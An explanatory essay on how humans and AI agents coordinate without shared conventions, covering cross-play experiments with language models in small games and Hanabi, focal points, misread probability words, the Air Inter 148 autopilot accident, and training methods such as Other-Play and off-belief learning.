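Partners who don't know whether they share a code sometimes have an option that doesn't need one but reduces their reward. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) built a small game with such an option in *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess adds 10 to the team's reward and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which changes the reward. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game reaches Bob, he can decline to guess and take 0.5.

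Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended. If he guesses, the expected reward is 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10.

| What they do | Expected joint reward |
|---|---|
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses | 20q − 10 |

Using the light beats removing the wall only if q, the probability that the receiver reads the signal as Alice intends, is above 0.75. Nothing in the game favours "on means cat" over "on means dog", so Alice has no reason to put q above 0.5 with a stranger. At 0.5, signalling and leaving the receiver to guess yields an average of 0, so she should remove the wall.

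Bob's threshold is lower than Alice's because she has already given up the safe option by the time he sees the light. Guessing is better for him than exiting whenever q is above 0.525. At q = 0.6, he should therefore guess, even though Alice should not have signaled.

Removing the wall still requires some common ground. Alice has to trust that Bob will look, that he uses "cat" and "dog" as she does, and that he wants to win. If he names the visible animal correctly with probability r, her expected reward is 20r − 15, which exceeds the reward of 1 for exiting only if r is above 0.8. Hu and colleagues trained some agents on the assumption that their partner acts at random, and these agents chose to exit.

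They also trained ten agents separately by self-play, the usual method, in which an agent learns with the partner it will be tested with. They then paired agents from different training runs, a test called cross-play. About half the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10. Each agent had learned one of the two perfect codes, and nothing in its training indicated that there was another. Agents trained by off-belief learning, a method designed to prevent such arbitrary codes, removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner.

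### Language models playing Cat and Dog

A language model has already learned how people use lights and words, and it can read a description of this game before playing. That might be enough for two models from different companies to settle on the same code, or at least to detect that they don't share one.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used nine small games to test zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner at the first attempt, without earlier contact or joint training. They told the agents that they would play with independently developed partners and asked them to do well in those pairings. Text agents read the situation and chose one action at a time, while code agents wrote a program with rules for both roles before play began.

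In Cat and Dog, text agents from different models scored well below the safe 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It then signalled on the assumption that switching the light on usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the natural convention was "light on = dog" and guessed accordingly, so the team lost 10 points. Gemini had considered the wall and called it very safe, but signalled to try for the full 10 points.

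The code agents' results show where agreement fails. In the first column of this table, both players used rules from the same program. In the other columns, Alice's rules came from one program and Bob's from another. The last column shows the effect of a shared instruction, discussed below.

| Model | Same program | Separate programs, same model | Different models | Different models, shared instruction |
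|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 | 4.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose their codes consistently and did worst with other models. Claude did badly even with itself because it chose different codes on different runs. The same-model figures are rough, since each model wrote only six programs, which gives three pairings. But the drop from the first column to the third is large for every model. The average falls from 9.75 to −0.5, slightly worse than if Bob had tossed a coin.

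Many of the models put the words in order and matched the first animal to the first state of the light. "Cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, but the models ordered the light's states differently. Some put "on" before "off", which is not alphabetical, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so matched "cat" to "off". Hayler and colleagues point out that translation could change the result of even a consistent alphabetical rule, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

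In another game, with blue and red levers and square and circle signals, three models chose incompatible codes. Grok paired the words in the order they appeared in the instructions, so a square meant blue. Gemini sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek used a square to mean "same lever as last time".

Players also fail to coordinate when their programs have different rules about who goes first. In a game modelled on a video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, two players must pass each other in a tunnel whose middle fits only one. Claude's program made the player heading right wait, while GPT-5.2's program gave that player priority. If Claude heads right, each waits for the other. If GPT-5.2 heads right, both try to enter at once and the game blocks them.

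### Whether copies and stronger models do better

Most text agents did worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical instance. Two copies of one model ought to have the best chance of sharing a code, because whatever seems natural to one should seem natural to the other. But GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75% before it was told. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave the copy playing Bob no information about the animal.

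Longer reasoning has mixed effects. GPT-5 mini scored 3.2 with low reasoning effort and 0.9 with high effort. Hayler and colleagues also report a decline for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its three scores (1.2, −0.75 and 0.4) are too close together, given their margins of error, to show a trend. They found that with more reasoning, the smaller models more often imagined a shared convention and assumed the partner would follow it. Some newer models showed the opposite pattern. This table shows the share of trials in which Alice removed the wall.

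| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

General capability is a poor guide to whether a model will detect that it has no shared code, and a new version can be better or worse at this than the last. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, scored exactly 5 in every game it played as Alice, which is possible only by removing the wall, while its predecessor had kept using the light. Qwen3-14B, a small model, played both roles correctly, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not.

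### Agreeing on how to act without an agreement

Partners who can't agree on a code for every game in advance might still agree on what to do when they have none. Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short instruction that names no particular game and that all the developers put into their agents' prompts. Their handwritten version rules out a plan if its signalling convention could be swapped for an equivalent one, or if two players with symmetric roles could trade places. It therefore rules out "on means cat" but allows removing the wall.

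In Cat and Dog, the instruction worked almost perfectly. In a repeat with four models and five games per pairing, every pairing of text agents scored exactly 5 with the instruction, while pairs of different models averaged 2.9 without it. Hayler and colleagues also gave the agents worked examples of good coordination from three other games. The average rose to 4.8, so the examples may have helped, but individual pairings still ranged from −1 to 7. With so few games, one wrong guess changes a pairing's average a lot.

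The instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions lowers scores when partners could do better than playing safe. One of the nine games is a version of Cat and Dog with levers instead of animals, repeated for ten rounds. Players who pay to reveal the answer every time finish with 50 points. Without the instruction, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 96 points and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 83, because they could establish a code in the early rounds and use it afterwards. With the instruction, both scored exactly 50, because they kept avoiding conventions even in later rounds, when using one was no longer a gamble.

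Hayler and colleagues think too much caution is better than too little. That seems right when a misread signal is very harmful and partners meet only once. It is less clear for a team that works together every day, because the team loses half the reward each time and can correct a failed signal the next day.

They also let language models write and revise the instruction automatically, keeping the versions that produced better cross-play. The winning text, about a third as long, instructed agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results further and brought modest gains when different models were paired.

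Neither version helped in a reduced form of Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. This form has three colours and three ranks, a perfect score is 9, and one wrong play reduces the score to 0. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" because GPT-5.2 had just drawn a red 1 that the team needed. The hint also applied to an older yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played a yellow 1. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that a partner would never point to a useless card, so it concluded that both cards were playable. It played the older one, and the game ended with a score of 0.

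The hint correctly identified two cards as 1s, and both players understood that. They differed in what else they inferred from Gemini's decision to mention those cards. A team can therefore agree on every explicit rule and still use different codes. In this version of Hanabi, the language models scored well below the 7.7 points that a reinforcement learning method had reached.

All these partners were AI systems, and different text agents played together in only a few of the games. Hayler and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models fail because they reason poorly about the partner or because they don't notice that no convention exists. They regard success in such simple games as necessary but not sufficient for coordination in the real world.

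### Can focal points replace agreement?

People often coordinate without any agreement, and the economist Thomas Schelling explained how. If two people try to name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking, random choices would match once in a hundred tries. But many people say 1, 50 or 100, because those numbers stand out and each person expects the other to notice them too. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Gemini justified sorting the levers alphabetically by calling it a "Schelling point".

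A focal point works only if the same thing stands out to both partners. In Cat and Dog, suppose a fraction x of agents finds "on means cat" natural and the rest find the reverse natural. Two agents drawn at random use the same code with probability x² + (1 − x)². Signalling beats the wall on average only if this probability exceeds 0.75, which requires x to be above about 0.85. Even if three quarters of the agents favour one code, the average reward from signalling is only 2.5, less than the wall gives.

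In two versions of a game from Hayler and colleagues, the labels on cards and moves help players coordinate in one and hinder them in the other. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C, and the second player responds. A safe pair of moves always earns 8. In the first version, two codes earn 10: A for 1 and C for 2, or the reverse. Nearly all the models' programs chose A for 1, and programs by different models averaged 9.5 together. Letters and numbers each have one familiar order, unlike animals and lights. In the second version, only the reverse code earns 10. Some programs followed the payoffs while others followed the alphabet, and the average fell to 6.5, less than the safe option earns.

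The coordination-friendly instruction lowered the score in the first of these versions from 9.5 to 7.1. It told the models to distrust a code they actually shared. Gemini's and DeepSeek's programs fell back on the safe 8, while most of Grok's and Claude's seem to have kept signalling.

In the Semantic Selection Game, both players choose a lever at the same time and want to choose the same one, but two levers are obvious choices for different reasons. One pays 1.01, slightly more than any other lever, and the other is marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, and the other models wavered. Because there were two good focal points, the models didn't settle on a shared one, even though the difference in payoff should have settled the choice for anyone trying to maximise the reward. With the instruction in their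 prompts, the models consistently chose 1.01, although neither payoffs nor arrows appear in it.

Focal points work better when a signal resembles what it stands for. In the game Hint-Guess, the first player shows one of her own cards to indicate one of her partner's. If she holds an identical card, she shows that. If she has nothing like the target but holds an exact match for the partner's other card, showing something else implies the target, because she would have shown the match if she had meant the other card. In nearly every case, text agents from four companies gave the hint a person would give, and they did about as well together as human players had in earlier research. The code agents mostly ignored the resemblance, sorted the cards instead and failed.

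For a team of people and machines, the question is whether the same things stand out to both. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 models with people who answered multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measures the probability that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. If ten people split 6, 2, 1 and 1 across four options, 32 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, or 36%, compared with an expected 25% if everyone chose at random.

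When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did, because people followed their own tastes. When told to coordinate, people caught up. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones, where the focal answer more often depended on cultural knowledge. The models tended to choose options that were structurally central in some way. More reasoning didn't help here either. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above.

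These scores measure agreement among models and agreement among people separately. Models can all agree with each other and still choose differently from people, so a high score doesn't mean that a person could rely on them to match her choice. A test in the same research comes closer to a mixed team. Aharon and colleagues matched GPT-oss models with choices that university students had made earlier in a game about dividing disks on a board. If both players assigned a disk to the same player, that player received it. If they disagreed, both received a penalty. The larger model did about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. Nearness seems to have stood out to both the students and the model, but neither side could adjust to the other because the students' choices were already recorded, and the players' interests partly conflicted.

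## When a person and a machine read the same expression differently

Someone typing ordinary English to a machine has much less reason to wonder whether they share a code than two strangers signalling with a lamp, because nearly every word works as expected. If Ruth had told her assistant to "zindle" the call an hour, it would have had good reason to ask what she meant. But "forward" had a meaning it could act on, so it moved the call without asking.

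When a receiver asks about unfamiliar terms instead of guessing, jargon is less risky than numbers, everyday words and ordinary actions. The question tends to reveal a gap in common ground that can go unnoticed when the expression is familiar.

### How a missing question becomes a confirmation

Klein and colleagues describe a misunderstanding between people over the word "presentation." Gary had given a talk in Scotland, and his colleague Dave agreed to repeat it in Vienna. Gary asked Veronica, his production associate, to send Dave the presentation. He meant everything he had used, including handouts for an exercise, but she took it to mean the slide file and sent that. Dave confirmed that he had received it. Gary discovered the mistake only the day before Dave left, when he noticed that Dave was still preparing material and asked to see the slides.

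Klein and colleagues call this the fundamental common ground breakdown. It has four steps:

1. Gary believes that Veronica knows he wants the handouts sent too.
2. Veronica doesn't know this, and doesn't know that she is supposed to.
3. She therefore doesn't ask.
4. Gary takes the missing question as confirmation that she knows.

The error then grows, because the first party interprets whatever the other says or does as if the other had the missing knowledge, and explains away small oddities. This continues until something happens that makes no sense to one of them. Klein and colleagues call such an event a coordination surprise.

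The fourth step is tempting because silence is often good evidence of understanding. Suppose Gary is 80% sure that Veronica will understand a request. If she would ask nine times out of ten when she didn't understand, and never when she did, her silence should raise his confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%. This is roughly what happens when she doesn't know a word. When she misreads a familiar word, however, she feels as sure as if she had read it correctly, so she never asks. She is then equally likely to stay silent whether or not she understood, and Gary should still be only 80% sure. His mistake is to raise his confidence in this case too.

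For the same reason, Klein and colleagues doubt that having receivers report back would generally help. They think Veronica would have spelled out what she was sending only if she had been unsure, and in that case she would have asked.

Even a direct question can fail if the two sides read a familiar word in it differently. In a flight simulation, an airline crew faced a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge, but he knew that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

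### A number on a control panel

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter 148, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg, hit a mountain about 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had begun the final descent at the right place, but the aircraft came down at 3,300 feet per minute when the approach called for about 800. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concentrated on how that descent rate came about.

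While preparing the approach, the captain had correctly converted the 5.5% slope on his chart into an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, a pilot could give the autopilot either an angle or a vertical speed. Pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same window, and a separate button switched between the two modes.

| Active mode | Number in the window | What the autopilot did with it |
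|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | 3.3 | Descended at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute at normal approach speed |
| Vertical speed | 33 | Descended at 3,300 feet per minute |

Each click of the knob changed the angle by 0.1 degrees or the vertical speed by 100 feet per minute, depending on the mode, so 33 clicks from zero entered either 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute. The window showed the active mode, but in letters a third the size of the numerals. The Commission considered the error almost impossible to detect from the displayed value alone.

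The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), a chapter of the same report, states that investigators could not establish the reason for the descent rate with any certainty and kept three hypotheses. In the first, the pilots believed the autopilot was in angle mode, either because they had forgotten to switch or because they had pressed an identical button nearby that changed the altitude units. In the second, the captain knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled "33" out of habit, because 3.3 was the figure from his briefing. The Commission rated both "quite probable". The third was a fault in the control panel, which it rated "not very probable" in one chapter and "very improbable" in another.

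Only the first hypothesis is a clear case of two readings, in which the captain entered a number as an angle and the autopilot executed it as a speed. In the second, the captain entered a number without thinking about its unit. The shared knob and the similar numbers made both errors easier, but a clearer indication of the mode would have done less to prevent the second, because the captain knew the mode.

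If the first hypothesis is right, the accident closely follows the four steps of the breakdown. The captain assumed the autopilot would treat his entry as an angle. The autopilot was in the other mode, where 3,300 feet per minute is a valid command, so it accepted the entry without a warning. The aircraft then began to descend, as he expected. A value that was invalid in that mode might have stopped him, just as a "5" from Omar would have revealed that the robot numbered the days differently.

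The crew still had other evidence. The vertical speed indicator reached the end of its scale and turned amber, the nose was unusually low, and the speed rose. The captain extended the airbrakes to slow down, apparently without asking why the aircraft was speeding up. The Commission attributed this partly to workload, as both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and partly to poor cross-checking between them. Both were also new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. They had about one minute between the start of the descent and the impact.

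The Commission of Investigation found at least two very similar incidents involving other crews in different countries, which neither the manufacturers nor the certification authorities had known about. One airline had forbidden its pilots to use the angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training. Reported incidents suggested that such errors went unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. The Commission's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) called for the window to show each value unambiguously in its own units, and for the target to appear on the pilots' main flight display as well, where they are trained to check what they have entered.

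### What "possible" means to people and to language models

The Commission graded its explanations in words such as "quite probable", to which readers may attach very different numbers. Language models now routinely use these words when they give advice. This creates the same risk as the A320's window, because the word is familiar and gives neither the person nor the model a reason to check its meaning.

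In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model assigned every expression a probability ten times, using whole numbers from 0 to 100. The human figures came from Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's older synthesis of 20 studies.

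On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was in "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. The human average is misleading because few people mean 37. They split into two groups, one reading "possible" as close to 0 and the other as close to 50.

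The differences are smaller for the other words. Petridis and colleagues added the averages for pairs of opposites, which would total 100 if the two words split the scale exactly.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 98 | 99.9 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| Improbable and probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| Unlikely and likely | 85 | 95.7 |

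For "unlikely" and "likely", the models' total is almost 11 points higher than people's, an average of a little over 5 points per word. The models gave higher numbers than people to both positive and negative words. The paper's analysis only weakly supports the upward bias for negative words that its abstract singles out. The extra shift for negative words averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive.

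Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. Someone who has learned what one assistant means by a word can't safely assume that another means the same thing. In another test, each model chose a word for a given number and then, in a separate query, turned that word back into a number. For most models the second number was reasonably close to the first, but a few did no better than chance, so a reader can infer little about the number from the word those models choose.

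These results, from much newer models, fit earlier ones. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English probability words but not for others, and that the differences also appeared in Chinese contexts. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem and colleagues, 2024) found that most models ranked such expressions broadly as people do. However, models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it came with a statement they rated as true than with one they rated as false, an effect that a test of isolated words can't reveal. People did this too, but much less. If Omar writes that a valve is "probably" stuck, a model that rates the statement as false may understate how sure Omar is.

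### A decision that depends on one word

Suppose a monitoring assistant tells Omar that a boiler leak is "possible". An inspection costs €400 and will catch any leak. An undetected leak costs €1,000. Inspecting is worthwhile if the probability of a leak is above 400/1,000, or 40%.

If the assistant uses "possible" as the average model does, the word stands for a 51% chance. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of €510, so Omar should inspect. If he reads the word as 37%, the average for people, he expects doing nothing to cost only €370 and skips the inspection. This misreading costs him €110 on average each time. If he is among the people for whom "possible" means about 5%, he would skip any inspection priced above €50.

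The error also runs in the other direction. If Omar tells a scheduling agent that a leak is "possible", meaning 5%, and the agent takes the word to mean 51%, it will order a €400 inspection to avoid an expected loss of €50.

The difference between 37% and 51% changes the decision only when the threshold lies between them. A gap of 5 points, as with "likely", will matter less often. But when the gap matters, Omar will find it hard to discover. A leak can happen whether the chance is 37% or 51%, so no single outcome shows that he misread the word. He would need about 50 warnings, and a record of what followed each, to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. By contrast, Ruth discovered her misunderstanding as soon as she joined an empty call.

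### A model's confidence and the reader's

Even if people and models agreed on what the words mean, a model's words might still misstate its confidence. A model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how confident it is in an answer. Petridis and colleagues cite a review in which Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters conclude that the confidence models express in words is less reliable than this internal measure and more prone to overconfidence. Petridis and colleagues also cite work by Tanneru and colleagues, in which models asked for a confidence score gave nearly the maximum whether or not their answer was correct, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the score even by interpreting it exactly as stated.

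Readers also misjudge how accurate a model's answers are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. They compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence and called the difference the calibration gap. People consistently overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

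A reader's estimate of how likely a model's answer is to be correct can be wrong for three reasons: the model's internal confidence may not match its accuracy, its wording may not match its internal confidence, and the reader may interpret the wording differently than the model does. Comparing the numbers that people and models attach to "likely" measures only the third. It also misses the effect of length, which readers treated as a signal of confidence even though it does not literally express confidence.

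### When an action looks like a lesson

Both people and machines can read a message into behaviour. A robot that learns what someone wants by watching her has to interpret her actions either literally or pedagogically. If it reads them literally, it assumes she is simply doing the task. If it reads them pedagogically, it assumes she has chosen her actions to teach it what she wants, so it can also learn from what she chose not to do.

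In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan studied common-interest games and asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that the person it is watching is literal or pedagogic when it doesn't know which.

Two aisles of equal length lead to the boiler. On one day in five, the left aisle has wet paint on the floor. Omar always knows when the paint is there and never walks on it. On dry days he takes either aisle equally often. The inspection robot watches him and then has to carry parts to the boiler. The left aisle is quicker for the robot, so taking it is worth 10 to the team on a dry day, but 0 if the robot drives through paint. The right aisle is always worth 6.

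Suppose the robot sees Omar take the right aisle. On a literal reading, Omar often goes right on dry days too, so the probability that the left aisle is dry is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), or two thirds. The left aisle is worth 6.7 on average, more than the right aisle's 6, so the robot goes left. On a pedagogic reading, Omar would have gone left on a dry day to show that it was safe. Since he went right, there must be paint, and the robot goes right as well. If Omar goes left, both readings send the robot left.

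The table gives the average payoff for each combination.

| | Robot reads him literally | Robot reads him as a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **Omar is simply walking to the boiler** | 8 | 7.6 |
| **Omar is teaching** | 8 | 9.2 |

The worst result comes from a robot that mistakes an arbitrary choice for a lesson and so avoids a dry aisle on 40% of days. A robot that misses a real lesson gets 8 instead of a possible 9.2, but that is no worse than if Omar had not tried to teach.

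Milli and Dragan proved that this order holds in every common-interest game of this kind. If U(person, robot) is the team's payoff, with the person's behaviour first and the robot's reading second, then:

U(ordinary, pedagogic) ≤ U(ordinary, literal) ≤ U(teaching, literal) ≤ U(teaching, pedagogic)

The first step holds because the literal robot's rule is the best response to someone who is simply acting. The second holds because a teacher departs from ordinary behaviour only in ways that leave a literal learner at least as well off. The third holds because the pedagogic robot's rule is the best response to a teacher. Teaching therefore never hurts a robot that reads people literally, but a robot that expects teaching can do worse than a literal one when the person is simply acting.

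The proof assumes that the robot has an exact model of how an ordinary person behaves and how a teacher teaches. Real teachers may choose different demonstrations from the ones that model predicts, so the pedagogic reading can also fail for this reason. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data supported their conclusion and showed how sensitive the pedagogic assumption is.

The theorem doesn't show that a robot should always read people literally, because it ranks the four outcomes but leaves out how likely each one is. If Omar teaches with probability t, the pedagogic reading earns 9.2t + 7.6(1 − t) on average and the literal reading earns 8, so the pedagogic reading is better whenever t is above one quarter. The robot should probably use the pedagogic reading when a person has agreed to give a demonstration, and the literal one when she is just getting on with her work.

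GPT-5.2 made a similar error in the Hanabi game when it read more into Gemini 3 Pro's hint than Gemini intended, but a single game does not test the theorem.

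## Conventions learned in training and why new partners miss them

Skilled Hanabi players often infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, as GPT-5.2 did. Unlike GPT-5.2, they are usually right, because they know what their partners mean by a hint. AI agents can also learn to do this by playing many games during training. But agents usually train with only one partner, and agents trained elsewhere may use the same hints differently.

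### Literal and conventional meaning in Hanabi

In the full two-player game, the partners build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. This uses up one of eight tokens, and a discard restores one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the standard rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but some researchers let it keep its points.

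Suppose Omar's partner hints "green" and points to one of Omar's cards when no green card is on the table or in the partner's own hand. Taken literally, the hint means that this card is green and Omar's other four are not. The card could be any of the ten green cards, and only the three 1s would fit on the empty stack, so playing it fails with probability 7/10. But if the partners have a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, Omar can play it safely. *Off-Belief Learning* uses a similar example. Another pair might use the same hint to mean that the card is worth keeping. Each convention works for partners who share it, but a player who follows the first will probably lose a life when the partner follows the second.

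### How self-play settles on a code

In self-play, one agent controls both players and gradually changes its behaviour to score more. At first, its hints are random and convey only their literal content. Suppose that, by chance, the sender names green slightly more often when the receiver's first card is useless. The receiver then gains by discarding its first card after a green hint. Once it does, the sender gains by naming green exactly when that card is useless. Each change reinforces the other until the code is fixed. A second training run that starts from different random numbers can settle on a different code that works just as well.

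*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect with 12 agents trained by the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading method for Hanabi. The agents differed in their random starting points and in details of their neural networks. They averaged 23.97 points in self-play, with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 in cross-play, with one another. One agent named the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. A developer could not have foreseen this problem from the self-play score.

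### Other-Play: training with scrambled labels

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and win only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play choose one of the nine, because that earns 1 with the training partner. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both pull the tenth lever, they earn 0.9.

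Other-Play leads an agent to the tenth lever by changing what it is rewarded for in training. The developer first lists the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of swapping labels that leave the game itself unchanged. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' policies, φ a relabelling and J the expected score. The agent then maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ.

In the lever game, relabelling means that an agent that always pulls the third lever has a partner who is equally likely to pull any of the first nine, so it earns only 1/9 on average. Relabelling never moves the tenth lever, so pulling it still earns 0.9.

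In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable but the numbers aren't, so during training each player sees the game in its own random colour scheme. A card that looks green to one player may look red to the other. A rule such as "the fifth colour means discard your first card" then stops earning points, because the partner sees a different colour.

Hu and colleagues prove that if all developers train their agents with Other-Play, no developer gains by switching to another training method, and that no other method with this property would do better. The proof assumes that labels mean nothing to anyone and that developers know all the symmetries. People do attach meaning to labels, so the proof doesn't cover them.

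| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly raised cross-play scores with almost no loss in self-play. But training agents to predict whether a card was playable, without Other-Play, raised cross-play scores slightly more, apparently because it encouraged them to act on the literal content of hints. Larger networks also learned arbitrary conventions that Other-Play's colour relabelling didn't prevent. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works under any relabelling because it treats all colours alike.

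### Off-belief learning: literal reading first

Off-belief learning is meant to remove arbitrary conventions of every kind, and it doesn't need a list of symmetries. It separates how an agent interprets the past from what it expects in the future. The agent estimates its hidden cards as if all past actions came from a fixed policy π₀, but plans as if everyone will from now on follow the policy it is learning, π₁. For each possible hidden hand h, let P₀(h) be its probability given what the agent has seen, if π₀ had chosen all past actions. The value of an action is then

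Σₕ P₀(h) × (expected score if the agent takes the action in h and everyone then follows π₁).

At level 1, π₀ chooses at random. A random player would name green whether or not the card was useful, so the agent learns almost nothing from the hint except which cards are green. The agent still has a reason to give hints, because it expects its partner to use the literal information well. An agent that also expected random play in the future would have no such reason, which is why the agents trained that way in Cat and Dog simply ended the game.

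Level 2 repeats the process with the level-1 policy as π₀. Since level-1 players tend to give useful hints, a level-2 receiver can infer that a hinted card is more likely to be useful. Each further level interprets past actions as if the level below had chosen them. In theory, a given π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, so separate training runs should produce compatible agents.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot that imitates people |
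|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

With almost no conventions, level 1 scored nearly 21 points out of 25, which is surprisingly good. Inferring more from hints added about three points. The Other-Play agents mainly used number hints to tell a partner to play, and they scored only 4.05 with an agent that Hu and colleagues had nudged towards colour hints. Level 4 scored 21.78 with the same agent. The last column shows results with a bot trained to copy moves from human games on an online platform, so it is only indirect evidence about live people.

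A higher-level agent can do worse than a lower-level one with some partners. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) paired the levels with one another, including a fifth from the released set. Level 1 averaged 21.09 points with a copy of itself but only 19.33 with level 5. When level 5 played a card immediately after a colour hint from level 1, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when the hint came from a copy of itself. Level 5 appears to have treated these hints as invitations to play, although they signalled much less when they came from level 1. Levels 2 to 5 worked well together, with each pair scoring roughly what its lower level scored with a copy of itself.

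### Codes that strangers can work out

Unlike Hanabi hints, arbitrary signals such as flashes or gestures have no literal content, so strangers need some other basis for choosing the same code. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found that they can use how much effort each signal takes and how often each meaning comes up.

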